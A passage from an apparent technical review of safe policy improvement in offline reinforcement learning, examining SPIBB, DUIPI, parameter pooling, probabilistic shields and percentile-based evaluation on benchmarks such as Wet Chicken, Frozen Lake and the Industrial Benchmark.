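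The other benchmark, Wet Chicken, simulates a small boat on a river that ends in a waterfall. The river is a grid of 25 squares. The current is strongest along one bank, and the turbulence is strongest along the other. The boat can drift, paddle back at half or full strength, or move left or right. The reward rises as the boat gets closer to the waterfall, but if the boat goes over the edge, it starts again far upstream. The baseline policy steers for the middle of the river and paddles back there, with 10% of its actions chosen at random. Unlike the baselines in the random environments, it is designed without knowledge of the optimal policy. Its performance is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for entirely random actions and 43.1 for the optimal policy.

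RaMDP again had the best mean, followed by the SPIBB family. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB had the highest average over its worst 1% of runs, and Basic RL's was too low to appear on the chart. The two papers differ on second place. In the shorter one, Scholl and colleagues rank the repaired Adv version ahead of Soft-SPIBB in the worst runs on Wet Chicken, whereas in the longer one Soft-SPIBB is slightly ahead on both benchmarks. The difference is probably small.

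DUIPI's results show that good worst runs on one benchmark don't establish safety on another. DUIPI looked like the safest method in the random environments with at least 100 trajectories, but it had one of the two worst means in Wet Chicken. Scholl and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the variance in a more complex environment. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB did well on both benchmarks, which is better evidence of safety, but it could still do badly in a third.

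The "provably safe" Adv method had no useful guarantee in these experiments either. The group chose the settings that performed best, which meant δ = 1 for all three soft methods. The theorem holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, which is zero for this setting. With the chosen ε of 1, the allowed loss in Wet Chicken would be 800, although returns there lie between 0 and 80. The only evidence for the method's safety in these tests is therefore its good worst runs, as it is for the methods without a proof.

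### Testing the guarantees

Scholl and colleagues then repeated the Wet Chicken experiment with settings that make the guarantee meaningful. They set ε to 0.01, which gives an allowed loss of 8, and required the bound to hold in at least 99% of runs. The baseline now chose 20% of its actions at random and had a performance of 29.5, so the guaranteed performance was 21.5.

They tested two versions of the Adv method. One calculates the error from the number of samples alone, using Hoeffding's inequality. The other uses an inequality by Maurer and Pontil, which also accounts for how much the recorded returns vary. DUIPI calculates its own bound from the estimated variance. The table shows the worst-1% averages over 10,000 runs, with DUIPI's bound in the last column.

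| Steps in the dataset | Adv, Hoeffding | Adv, Maurer–Pontil | DUIPI | DUIPI's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The bounds held in every run, although the chosen confidence level allowed up to 100 failures in 10,000. The Adv method's guaranteed performance of 21.5 is far below any it achieved in practice and only 0.8 above that of random actions. A user relying on the theorem alone would therefore know little more than that the new policy is probably not worse than acting at random.

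A dataset of one million steps averages 8,000 samples for each of the 125 combinations of square and action. Even with that much data, the Hoeffding version improved on the baseline by only 2.6 points in its worst runs, out of about 13 possible. Taking the variance into account raised the improvement to 5.9 points with the same guarantee.

Tightening the guarantee reduces the improvement. Lowering the allowed loss to ε = 0.005 raises the guaranteed performance to 25.5, but the worst-1% averages at one million steps drop to 30.9 and 33.2. Raising the confidence level from 99% to 99.9% lowers the averages much less, to 31.9 and 34.9, because δ enters the error only through a logarithm.

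DUIPI's bound is much more informative. With 500,000 steps, it is 37.2, only half a point below the measured worst-1% average. However, DUIPI approximates the variance, ignores correlations between the estimates and assumes that the action values follow a normal distribution, so there is no proof that its bound holds in other environments.

The Adv method's theorem requires independent returns, a condition this experiment doesn't strictly meet either. The Wet Chicken data come from one long trajectory, so two visits to the same square a few steps apart lead to returns that share most of their rewards.

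Scholl and colleagues left Πb-SPIBB out of the test because its theorem would require too much data. For an allowed loss of 8 at 95% confidence, they give a count threshold of 1,832,114 samples. The formula produces that figure only if 0.95 is used in place of δ = 0.05, and the correct value is about 2.07 million. With either threshold, SPIBB would return the baseline unless the dataset contained far more than 10 million steps.

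### How far tighter bounds narrow the gap

Part of this data requirement comes from the method of proof. The original SPIBB bound allows for the possibility that an action leads to any state in the environment, so the number of samples it requires grows in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* reduces this to logarithmic growth by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no steps. Instead of estimating the probabilities of all next states at once, the proof considers whether the agent moved to the first state, if not, whether it moved to the second, and so on. This doesn't change the performance of any policy, and nobody has to carry out the conversion, because it serves only to derive the bound. The required count threshold becomes

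N∧ = (32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) · log( 8|X|²|A|² / δ )

For the Wet Chicken example, this lowers the threshold from about 2.07 million samples to 1.18 million, which is still about 170,000 times the threshold of 7 that worked best in the performance tests. The reduction is greater in larger environments. With 100 states, 4 actions, returns of at most 1, an allowed loss of 0.1 and 90% confidence, the original formula requires about 100 million samples per action in each state and the new one about 21 million. Calculating the error from a beta distribution lowers the number further, but *More for Less* still puts it above 10 million and calls this infeasible in practice.

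The experiments in *More for Less* therefore use the new bounds to lower SPIBB's threshold while keeping the allowed loss the same. They calculate the allowed loss for an ordinary threshold under the original theorem, then find the lower threshold that gives the same loss under the new theorem. In the grid from the SPIBB experiments, a threshold of 20 gives an allowed loss of about 132 at 99% confidence under the original theorem, and the new theorem gives the same loss with a threshold of about 12. The lower threshold lets SPIBB improve on the baseline with less data, and in the grid it needed only about half as much with the beta version.

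But an allowed loss of 132 does not rule out any result in this grid, so the case for the lower threshold still depends on the measured worst-1% averages. Each of these is the mean of only ten runs, because the experiments used 1,000 repetitions.

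## Sharing data between similar actions: less data needed, worse bad runs (2025)

Tighter bounds lower the count threshold, but SPIBB still counts every action in every state separately. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pooled the data of actions whose outcomes depend on the same unknown probability in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*. Their version of SPIBB needed far less data to improve on the baseline policy, but in three of five test environments, some of its runs fell further below the baseline than runs of standard SPIBB did.

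### Counting samples together

In Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a standard test environment, an agent crosses an icy grid. Each move goes in the intended direction with a fixed probability, one third by default, and otherwise slips to one side. This probability is the same on every square, so a slip on one square is evidence about how likely slips are on the others.

Engelen and colleagues assume that someone can describe the environment in this way, as a *parametric MDP*. Each transition carries a formula such as p or 1 − p. Nobody needs to know the value of p, only which transitions have the same formula. Two combinations of state and action belong to the same group if all their formulas match, and the method estimates one set of probabilities for the whole group:

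P̂(x′ | x, a) = Σ N(y, b, y′) / Σ N(y, b)

The denominator counts every sample of every action in the group. The numerator counts the samples in which the transition with the same formula as x′ occurred. The method also compares the group's total count, rather than a single action's count, with the threshold. The rest of SPIBB stays the same.

In Engelen and colleagues' version of Gridworld, the 5 × 5 grid from the 2019 SPIBB experiments, all 100 combinations of square and action depend on a single p. Suppose the dataset contains five samples of each combination, 500 in total, and the threshold is 200. Standard SPIBB copies the baseline everywhere. With pooling, every action has 500 samples, so the method can change the policy in every square. Standard SPIBB would need 20,000 evenly spread samples to do the same, while pooling needs 200. The gap is wider with uneven data. An action that the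 baseline takes once per 1,000 episodes needs about 200,000 episodes to reach the threshold by itself, but with pooling it can reach the threshold even if it never appears in the dataset.

Pooling depends on the formulas being right. If one square is much icier than the rest, the pooled estimate for that square stays wrong however much data arrives, whereas a separate estimate would eventually become accurate. Engelen and colleagues suggest combining their method with structure learning, which Simão and Spaan had used to infer from the data which features depend on which.

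The formulas also have to match exactly. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) relaxes this condition. In its example, a Mars rover receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels, and the chance that communication succeeds at each position is a different known mixture of the two channels' reliabilities. Pooling alone would not combine the data because the formulas differ from place to place, but every observation still narrows the possible range of the two reliabilities.

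### Pruning

The other technique removes actions before looking at any data. For each state, it calculates the return the agent can guarantee even with the worst luck, and the return each action could give with the best luck. If an action's best-case return is below the state's guaranteed return, no optimal policy uses that action, whatever the probabilities are.

### The experiments

Engelen and colleagues tested both techniques in five environments with a threshold of 200, and also used a threshold of 1,000 in Rock-Paper-Scissors. They repeated each experiment with 1,024 random seeds and reported the mean, the worst-10% average and the worst-1% average. In the table, a parameter is an unknown probability that appears in the formulas.

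| Environment | States | Parameters | Technique that helped | Runs reported below the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 1 | Pooling | No |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | 1 | Pooling | Yes |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 0 | Pruning | No |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | 1,321 | 9 | Pooling | Yes |
| Taxi | 501 | 300 | Both | Yes |

Pruning made SPIBB about 100 times as data-efficient in Taxi and Pac-Man, and pooling gave a slightly larger gain in Gridworld and Rock-Paper-Scissors. In Taxi, combining the two techniques worked best.

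In Taxi, Resource Gathering and Rock-Paper-Scissors, some runs produced policies worse than the baseline, and the losses were more severe with pooling than with standard SPIBB. They appeared in the averages over both the worst 10% and the worst 1% of runs. Each worst-1% average covers only about ten runs, so the exact size of the losses is uncertain.

These results conflict with the paper's earlier claim that the pooled version is "guaranteed to perform equally well or better" than standard SPIBB. The argument is that pooling merges identical chance events into one larger sample, which leaves SPIBB's safety proof intact. The same threshold therefore gives the same allowed loss, but this doesn't guarantee that the policy is at least as good in every run, because pooling allows changes in states where standard SPIBB would still copy the baseline.

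### One wrong estimate in many states

Engelen and colleagues explain the losses by the pooling itself. A wrong estimate now affects many combinations of state and action at once.

The paper illustrates this with a Rock-Paper-Scissors game of 20 rounds, in which the agent gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The opponent favors the move that would have beaten the agent's previous one. After the agent plays rock, the opponent plays paper 40% of the time, and rock and scissors 30% each. The agent's best reply is scissors, which gains 0.1 per round on average, while paper gains 0 and rock loses 0.1. If the bias is the same after every move and later rounds count as much as earlier ones, the optimal policy earns 2 over the whole game and the worst possible policy earns −2. The baseline chooses the optimal move about 95% of the time and earns about 1.85.

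Thirty games contain 600 rounds, or about 200 for each of the agent's three possible previous moves, which is enough for pooled counts to reach the threshold. Standard SPIBB still copies the baseline everywhere, because each state belongs to one particular round and so can't have occurred more than 30 times. It therefore can't do worse than the baseline with this dataset.

The pooled method can mistake a wrong answer for the best one. If the opponent happens to have played rock in more than a third of the 200 rounds after the agent's rock, paper looks like a better answer than scissors. The table gives the approximate chance that some wrong answer looks best, ignoring the effect of the agent's move on later rounds.

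| Pooled samples for one previous move | Chance that a wrong answer looks best |
|---|---|
| 200 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

After a single error of this kind, the agent plays paper whenever it has just played rock. It still correctly plays rock after paper, so it alternates between the two, and half of its rounds earn nothing. It therefore earns about 1 over the game instead of 2, well below the baseline's 1.85.

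When estimates are separate, an unlucky sample in one state does not affect the next, and good and bad luck largely cancel out within a single run. A pooled estimate repeats the same error in every round that follows the same move, so errors cancel out only over many runs. This protects the mean but not the worst runs.

Pooling does not always have this effect. Engelen and colleagues report no losses in Gridworld, even though pooling is more complete there than in any of the other environments. This is probably because a poor estimate of p rarely changes the best route. The intended direction is the most likely one whenever p is above a quarter, so moving towards the goal usually remains the right choice. The Gridworld baseline also picks a non-optimal action about half the time, which leaves more room for improvement than in Rock-Paper-Scissors. In Resource Gathering, by contrast, p is the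 chance of an attack on a square with an enemy, and an estimate that is too low makes every such square look safer than it is.

The explanation is harder to apply to Taxi. Engelen and colleagues describe the 300 parameters of their version as the probabilities of the 300 possible starting situations. Dietterich introduced the original task in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. Every action in that task has a fixed result, so a wrong estimate of how often each starting situation occurs would not change the best route from any of them. Either Engelen and colleagues' version contains other randomness or the bad runs in Taxi have a different cause.

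### Does a higher threshold solve the problem?

Engelen and colleagues reply that a higher count threshold suppresses the losses and keeps most of the savings in data. Their evidence comes from Rock-Paper-Scissors, where they raised the threshold from 200 to 1,000. The calculation above supports them, since it shows the chance of a misleading estimate falling from 17% to 1%. Collecting the extra data takes few games, because about 150 games supply 1,000 pooled samples for each previous move, while standard SPIBB would need at least 1,000 games to reach that count in any state and far more in most of them.

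A threshold of 1,000 may not remove the problem completely. When the counts have only just reached it, the chance that at least one of the three separate estimates is misleading is about 3%, which is still enough to fill the worst 1% of runs. A threshold of about 1,500 would bring the chance below 1%, but this figure depends on the opponent's true probabilities, which a practitioner wouldn't know, and a weaker bias would require a higher threshold. Engelen and colleagues did not report a higher threshold for Taxi or Resource Gathering.

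A threshold that works for standard SPIBB is therefore a poor guide for the pooled version. In standard SPIBB, 200 samples justify changing one action in one state, while with pooling they can justify changes in hundreds of states. It makes sense to require more samples for the pooled version, and pooling makes them easy to collect.

Another option is to keep track of the uncertainty after pooling. The pooled version of SPIBB treats a group's estimate as exact once the group passes the threshold. Schnitzer and colleagues also pool the counts of transitions with equal formulas, but they calculate a confidence interval for each formula and plan for the least favorable case, as the robust MDP method does. Engelen and colleagues mention a similar approach as future work and expect it to be more cautious.

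### Losses within the allowed loss

Their other reply is that every observed loss stayed within the allowed loss ζ. They fixed the threshold first and then calculated ζ from it, using the bound from *More for Less* with δ = 0.05. Galesloot and colleagues describe this order as the usual practice with SPIBB. In Taxi, ζ is about 2,895.

A loss that large is impossible under the standard Taxi rules. The agent gets −1 for an ordinary step, 20 for delivering the passenger and −10 for a forbidden pickup or drop-off attempt. Farama Foundation's *Taxi* ends an episode after 200 steps, so the worst possible return is −2,000, from 200 forbidden pickups. The best possible return is below 20. The allowed loss is therefore more than 40% larger than the range of possible returns. Without the step limit, a discount factor of 0.95 would keep every return above about −200, and one of 0.99 above about −1,000.

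The values for Rock-Paper-Scissors are similarly uninformative:

| Threshold | Allowed loss | Gap between winning and losing all 20 rounds | Gap between the best and worst policies, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41.36 | 40 | about 4 |
| 1,000 | 19.09 | 40 | about 4 |

At both thresholds, even a policy that always chose the worst move would stay within the allowed loss, so the reply is not evidence that the bad runs were acceptable. At δ = 0.05, the guarantee also permits larger losses in up to 5% of runs, so it would not limit losses in the worst 1% of runs even if ζ were small.

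Pooling could still make the guarantee more useful, because it takes far fewer games to reach a high threshold. The allowed loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the threshold. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, it would fall to 4, the point at which the guarantee begins to rule anything out, at a threshold of about 23,000, which takes about 3,500 games with pooling. Reducing the allowed loss to 0.5 would take about 1.5 million samples for each previous move, or about 220,000 games with pooling. Standard SPIBB would need 1.5 million samples for each of the three actions in every state, or at least 4.5 million games even for a state that occurs in every game.

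## Excluding dangerous actions: the worst runs and a second meaning of safety (2026)

Engelen and colleagues gave SPIBB extra knowledge about which probabilities are equal. Galesloot and colleagues gave it a list of unsafe states and excluded the actions too likely to lead there. On small datasets, excluding these actions raised mean performance and generally raised the worst-1% average even more. It also addresses the danger that the baseline policy itself may be unsafe, which comparisons with that policy don't take into account.

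### How a shield works

A *shield* is a filter that blocks actions too likely to lead to an unsafe state. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes shielding as runtime enforcement, meaning the shield restricts the agent while it acts. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the main drawback is that someone must supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. Galesloot and colleagues estimate the probabilities in this model from the offline dataset and apply the shield while computing the policy. They still need to know which states are unsafe, which are goals, and which next states each action can lead to.

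The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the probability of each transition from the dataset and place a confidence interval around the estimate.
2. For each action, calculate the chance of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state, using the least favorable probabilities that the intervals allow and assuming the safest choices afterwards.
3. Forbid the action unless this chance is above 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk.

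In symbols, the worst-case chance of success for action a in state x is

Q(x, a) = min Σ P(x′ | x, a) · V(x′), with V(x) = maxₐ Q(x, a)

The minimum is over all probabilities within the intervals, and V is 1 in goal states and 0 in unsafe states.

Suppose an agent on a frozen lake considers a move with three possible outcomes, and θ is 20%.

| Outcome | Estimate | Interval | Least favorable case | Chance of success from there |
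|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square nearer the goal | 70% | 60–80% | 60% | 95% |
| Square to the side | 20% | 10–30% | 20% | 90% |
| Hole in the ice | 10% | 0–20% | 20% | 0% |

The shield blocks the move because the chance of success is only 75% in the least favorable case. The estimates alone give 84.5%, which would be enough to allow it.

The width of the intervals depends on the number of samples, N. Hoeffding's inequality extends the interval on each side of the estimate by

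√( log(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

where δ_T is the accepted probability of error for one transition. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the total error probability evenly among the transitions. On a lake of 64 squares with four actions and three outcomes each, a total of 10% gives intervals as wide as those in the example at about 480 samples. If the estimates stay the same, the shield allows the move only after about 2,150 samples. SPIBB's count threshold in the Frozen Lake experiments was 3.

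When no action passes the test, the shield allows the safest action and any others whose chance of success is within a small margin, κ, of the safest action's.

### Adding the shield to SPIBB and DUIPI

Galesloot and colleagues first apply the shield to the baseline policy, setting the probability of each forbidden action to zero and dividing the removed probability equally among the allowed actions. If a baseline chooses four actions with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the shield forbids the last, the others rise to 43.3%, 33.3% and 23.3%. SPIBB then copies this *shielded baseline* for actions with too few samples and optimizes over the remaining allowed actions. It never chooses a forbidden action, however many samples the dataset contains.

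SPIBB's guarantee of approximate improvement is now relative to the shielded baseline, which can perform worse than the original. A forbidden action may have been risky but high in reward, and the equal division can move its probability to actions with little reward. A shielded policy can therefore improve on the shielded baseline and still perform worse than the policy already in use.

DUIPI works differently. It lowers the value of uncertain actions instead of tying them to the baseline:

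U(x, a) = Q̂(x, a) − ν · √Var(Q̂(x, a))

Here Q̂ is the action's expected return in the estimated model, and ν sets the size of the penalty. Suppose action A has an estimated value of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and action B has 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. With ν = 0.1, their penalized values are 0.98 and 1.14, so DUIPI ranks B higher. With ν = 1, the values are 0.8 and 0.6, so it ranks A higher.

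The variance combines uncertainty about the transition probabilities, the rewards and the values of later states. DUIPI (Diagonal Approximation of Uncertainty Incorporating Policy Iteration) passes this uncertainty back from each state to the states that lead to it. It is called "diagonal" because it leaves out correlations. If the action values were normally distributed and the variance correct, the true value would be above U with a probability of 84% when ν = 1. Galesloot and colleagues set ν to 1 in two environments, but to only 0.1 and 0.05 in the others, which correspond to probabilities of 54% and 52%.

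A variance penalty doesn't reliably exclude unknown actions. Scholl and colleagues found that DUIPI could choose actions that never occurred in the dataset, and they greatly improved its results by setting the probability of such actions to zero where possible. The shielded version gives every forbidden action a value of minus infinity, so a high estimated reward can't outweigh the danger.

### The experiments

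Galesloot and colleagues compared SPIBB and DUIPI with and without a shield in four environments:

| Environment | States | Unsafe event | SPIBB's count threshold | Tolerated risk θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | Entering one of five traps | 3 | 20% |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | Going over the waterfall | 7 | 20% |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | Falling into a hole | 3 | 20% |
| Pacman | 117,649 | Meeting a ghost | 3 | 1% |

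They added the traps because the usual random environments have no unsafe states. Pacman is a 7 × 7 maze with two randomly moving ghosts. It has 49³ states, one for each combination of positions of the agent and the two ghosts. The baselines mix a simple strategy with random actions, and the methods use a baseline estimated from the data, as in the work of Simão and colleagues. Each experiment had 1,000 runs, so the worst-1% average is the mean of the ten worst.

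With little data, the shielded methods had better means and generally better worst-1% averages. The gain was generally larger in the worst runs than in the mean. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded methods performed similarly, although the shielded ones usually reached that level with less data. Some worst runs were so poor that Galesloot and colleagues cut off the main charts at −60 for Wet Chicken, −5 for Frozen Lake and −4 for the random environments.

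The largest difference was in Pacman, where the shielded methods' average over their worst 1% of runs exceeded the unshielded methods' average over all runs at every dataset size. This implies that shielding improved performance generally as well as protecting against rare bad runs, since an unshielded method that failed only once in a hundred runs would have a much higher mean.

The shield's benefit was less clear in two other results. In the random environments, the shielded methods started with means slightly below zero, because many actions there carry some risk of eventually leading to a trap. In some environments, the shielded baseline got worse as the dataset grew, because narrower intervals let more actions pass the fixed threshold, including some that lowered performance. Galesloot and colleagues chose a threshold that works well on small datasets, where the shield helps most. If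 they tuned it in the test environments, as Laroche and colleagues tuned RaMDP, the comparison makes the shield look better than it is.

### How much comes from extra knowledge?

The shielded methods use more information than the unshielded ones. In Pacman, the shield's designer specifies that meeting a ghost is unsafe and which positions can follow each move. Unshielded SPIBB has to learn about ghosts from the rewards in the dataset. Most of Pacman's roughly 470,000 state-action pairs probably have few samples or none, and in states missing from the data, the estimated baseline chooses actions at random.

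When data are scarce, the shield depends heavily on this knowledge. On the 64-square lake, with four samples of an action, every interval from the formula runs from 0 to 1. The counts then don't affect the worst-case calculation, and only the map of possible transitions and the list of unsafe states can distinguish one action from another. SPIBB with a threshold of 3 may already change the policy based on those four samples.

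The low threshold probably also widens the gap, because a higher threshold might have improved unshielded SPIBB's worst runs without any knowledge of unsafe states.

A fairer test of the intervals would add a third method that is given the map and the unsafe states but builds its shield from the estimated probabilities alone. The charts do include a shielded baseline, but comparing it with shielded SPIBB shows what policy improvement adds once the dangerous actions are gone. Using the extra knowledge is legitimate, since an engineer often knows which states are dangerous long before knowing how likely they are. Without the fairer test, though, the results support using such knowledge more strongly than they support this way of estimating the risk.

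### A dangerous baseline

A policy can match an unsafe baseline at the first percentile and be just as dangerous, like the delivery robot that keeps falling down the stairs. Suppose that reaching the far side of a lake gives a reward of 1, falling into a hole gives −1, and later rewards count in full.

| Policy | Reaches the goal | Falls | Neither | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.4 |
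| Learned policy A | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Learned policy B | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.3 |

If a method returned policy A in all 1,000 runs, its first percentile would be 0.5, above the baseline's 0.4. The method would meet the criterion for safe policy improvement with no allowed loss, although policy A falls on a quarter of its trips. A method that always returned policy B would fail the same criterion, even though policy B never falls.

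The worst-1% average has the same limitation, and more runs don't remove it, because performance combines the falls with the rest of the reward.

In Frozen Lake, Galesloot and colleagues saw cautious behavior like policy B's. With little data, the shielded methods avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. The formal requirement is to reach the goal without first falling into a hole, so a policy that never reaches it also violates the requirement, even though the agent comes to no harm.

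### When a negative return signals danger

Galesloot and colleagues judged a policy's safety by whether its performance was negative. In their four environments, unsafe states bring a negative reward and all other states bring zero or more. A policy with negative performance must therefore have some chance of entering an unsafe state. In Frozen Lake, the shielded methods almost never returned such a policy, which is good evidence that they avoided the most dangerous policies.

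A positive performance, however, doesn't show that a policy is safe. In the lake example, the baseline falls on 30% of trips and still has a positive performance. If every trip ends either at the goal, with a reward of g, or in a hole, with a penalty of c, performance is positive whenever the chance of falling is below g / (g + c). This limit drops as the penalty grows. With g = 1, it is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 1% for a penalty of 99.

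Wet Chicken shows how much the reward design matters. Galesloot and colleagues added a large penalty for going over the waterfall. Scholl and colleagues used no such penalty, so no policy in their experiments can have a negative return, however often the boat falls.

A safe policy can also have a negative return if ordinary steps carry a penalty. Brorholt and colleagues tested a task called Gravity, in which an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and receives a small penalty for each step. They recorded the reward and the chance of an unsafe episode separately, and averaged each over 100 training runs. The agents learned by trial and error, without an offline dataset.

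| Agent in Gravity | Mean reward | Chance of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned shield, updated every 250 episodes | −2.32 | 0.0% |

The agent without a shield had the highest reward but crashed in almost every episode. The agent with the negative reward had no measurable risk. Judging safety by the sign of the reward would wrongly rank the first agent as safer.

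### What the shield guarantees

Galesloot and colleagues guarantee that each allowed action carries a risk of at most θ if the agent makes the safest choices from then on. But the learned policy doesn't have to make those choices, and it may take another risky action in the next state.

Suppose a route has ten shortcuts, each with a 10% chance of a fall, and a safe detour around every one. With θ = 20% and precise estimates, the shield allows each shortcut, since the agent could take detours for the rest of the trip. A policy that takes all ten shortcuts has a 65% chance of a fall. Brorholt and colleagues note the same limitation in their similar shield, which has no memory and does not account for the risk that an agent has already taken.

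Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by tracking a risk budget for the whole trip. With a budget of 20%, taking one shortcut reduces the permitted risk for the rest of the trip to 11.1%, and taking a second reduces it to 1.2%. The shield then prevents the agent from choosing the third shortcut with certainty, which keeps the total risk at or below 20%. Like the other robust shields, this one needs intervals that contain the true probabilities.

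Galesloot and colleagues accepted a 10% probability that some interval would miss the true value. Their proof also assumes that every state has an action that passes the test, so it doesn't cover the fallback to the safest available action. Even where the assumption holds, the shield may allow an action above the tolerated risk in up to a tenth of datasets, and those datasets could account for all of the worst 1% of runs. The evidence for improvement in the worst 1% therefore comes from the 1,000 measured runs rather than the proof.

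## Deep offline reinforcement learning: the tenth percentile from a few runs

Galesloot and colleagues could do 1,000 runs because their methods compute policies from counts. Training a neural network takes far more computation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimated that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari video games would take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor. At that rate, the first percentile, which needs at least 299 runs, would take about 60,000 days. They found that researchers usually do 3 to 10 runs per task. Even the 300-run helicopter experiment of 2019 reported no tail smaller than the worst 10%. Two studies by a group at Siemens report the tenth percentile, one from only ten repetitions and the other from five.

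### Two industrial studies

*Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2020) mainly uses the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator with the delays and noise typical of wind or gas turbines. The researchers mixed each of three baseline policies (bad, mediocre and optimized) with between 0% and 100% random actions, which gave 16 datasets of 100,000 steps each. Their method, MOOSE, trains four neural networks to predict how the system will behave, then tests candidate policies in episodes simulated by these networks. It penalizes policies for reaching situations unlike those in the data. *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues, 2022) compares nine methods on the same 16 datasets.

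The offline methods date from 2018 to 2021, so the rankings are now mainly of historical interest. MOOSE had the best tenth percentile on 14 datasets in 2020. In 2022, either MOOSE or WSBC, a related method by the same group, came first on 14.

Both studies calculate the score in the same way:

1. Train the method on one dataset with several random seeds (ten in 2020, five in 2022). The seed determines the network's starting weights and other chance events in training.
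2. Measure the current policy in the simulator at regular intervals, averaging ten episodes each time.
3. Keep the measurements from the last 10% of training and pool them over all seeds.
4. Report the tenth percentile of the pooled values.

The values are pooled because a practitioner doesn't know when to stop training. With an image classifier, one can track errors on held-out images and stop when they are lowest. Offline reinforcement learning has no equally reliable check, because a policy's quality can be measured reliably only in the real environment. The practitioner therefore stops at a more or less arbitrary point and deploys the current policy. If performance fluctuates during training, that policy may be much worse than the average. Drawing one of the pooled values at random imitates this choice, and nine draws out of ten reach or exceed the tenth percentile.

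This is a good reason to look at late fluctuations as well as final scores, but the stopping point need not be entirely arbitrary. In 2020, Swazinna and colleagues departed from their fixed training length on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, after the learned models began to predict that it would fall over too early. A practitioner could notice the same problem without running the real robot.

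### Five seeds are not fifty runs

Suppose each of five seeds contributes ten late measurements. The tenth percentile of these fifty values is then the fifth lowest. If one seed has failed and all its measurements lie below those of the other four, the reported tenth percentile is the fifth lowest of that seed's ten measurements, which is roughly its median score.

A tenth percentile estimated from five seeds can differ from the true one by chance. If training fails for 5% of seeds, the true tenth percentile is a success, but 23% of five-seed experiments include a failed seed, so their estimate is a failure. If training fails for 15% of seeds, the true tenth percentile is a failure, but 44% of five-seed experiments include no failed seed, so their estimate is a success.

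Using ten seeds reduces this problem, but if one seed fails, its values make up exactly the lowest tenth, and the score then depends on how the software calculates percentiles. If the failed seed's ten values are all −300 and the other 90 are all −70, the tenth percentile is −300 when taken as the value at rank 10, but −93 under a common interpolation rule.

The seeds for a given score also share one dataset of 100,000 steps, unlike the runs in the SPIBB experiments on small environments. The tenth percentile therefore reflects only the randomness of training and testing, not the risk that comes from the data. That risk can matter a great deal. In the helicopter experiments, plain DQN looked far better on a single dataset than over 20. The Industrial Benchmark datasets are ten times as large as the helicopter ones, so they may vary less, but neither study tested this.

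### The error estimate

In 2020, Swazinna and colleagues reported a standard error for each tenth percentile. They estimated it by multiplying the standard error of the mean of the pooled values by 1.7, a factor they had found by simulating normally distributed data. They considered the direct method, repeating the whole series of experiments, too resource-intensive.

A formula that Tanaka and Mahmood give for the uncertainty of a percentile confirms the factor. For the percentile at level q of n independent values, the standard error is approximately

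√( q(1 − q) / n ) / f

where f is the probability density at that percentile. For normal data with a standard deviation of 1, f is 0.1755 at the tenth percentile, so the standard error is 0.3 / 0.1755 = 1.71 times 1/√n, the standard error of the mean. At the first percentile, the factor is 3.7.

The rule requires independent values, and Swazinna and colleagues concede that theirs are not strictly independent. Consecutive measurements of one seed test nearly the same network. If r is the correlation between measurements of the same seed, and each seed contributes m of them, n pooled values are worth only about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones for estimating a mean. For five seeds with ten measurements each:

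| Correlation within a seed | Equivalent number of independent values | True standard error, compared with the calculated one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | the same |
| 0.5 | 9 | 2.3 times as large |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 3.0 times as large |
| 1 | 5 | 3.2 times as large |

The published scores allow a rough check. The 2022 comparison reprints results for MOOSE, BEAR and BCQ from a later journal version of the 2020 paper, so 48 combinations of method and dataset have two scores. If the standard errors were right and nothing else had changed, the two scores would differ by more than twice their combined standard error in about two cases. They do so in about a third of the cases. Some examples:

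| Method | Baseline and share of random actions | 2020 score | Journal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR | Bad, 60% | −98.3 ± 1.3 | −90 ± 1 |
| BCQ | Mediocre, 80% | −106.7 ± 2.4 | −125 ± 4 |
| MOOSE | Bad, 80% | −73.3 ± 0.3 | −71.3 ± 0.2 |
| MOOSE | Optimized, 20% | −60.35 ± 0.02 | −60.35 ± 0.02 |

Changes to the code or settings between the two versions could explain part of the difference. Still, one would expect this pattern if the calculated errors were too small.

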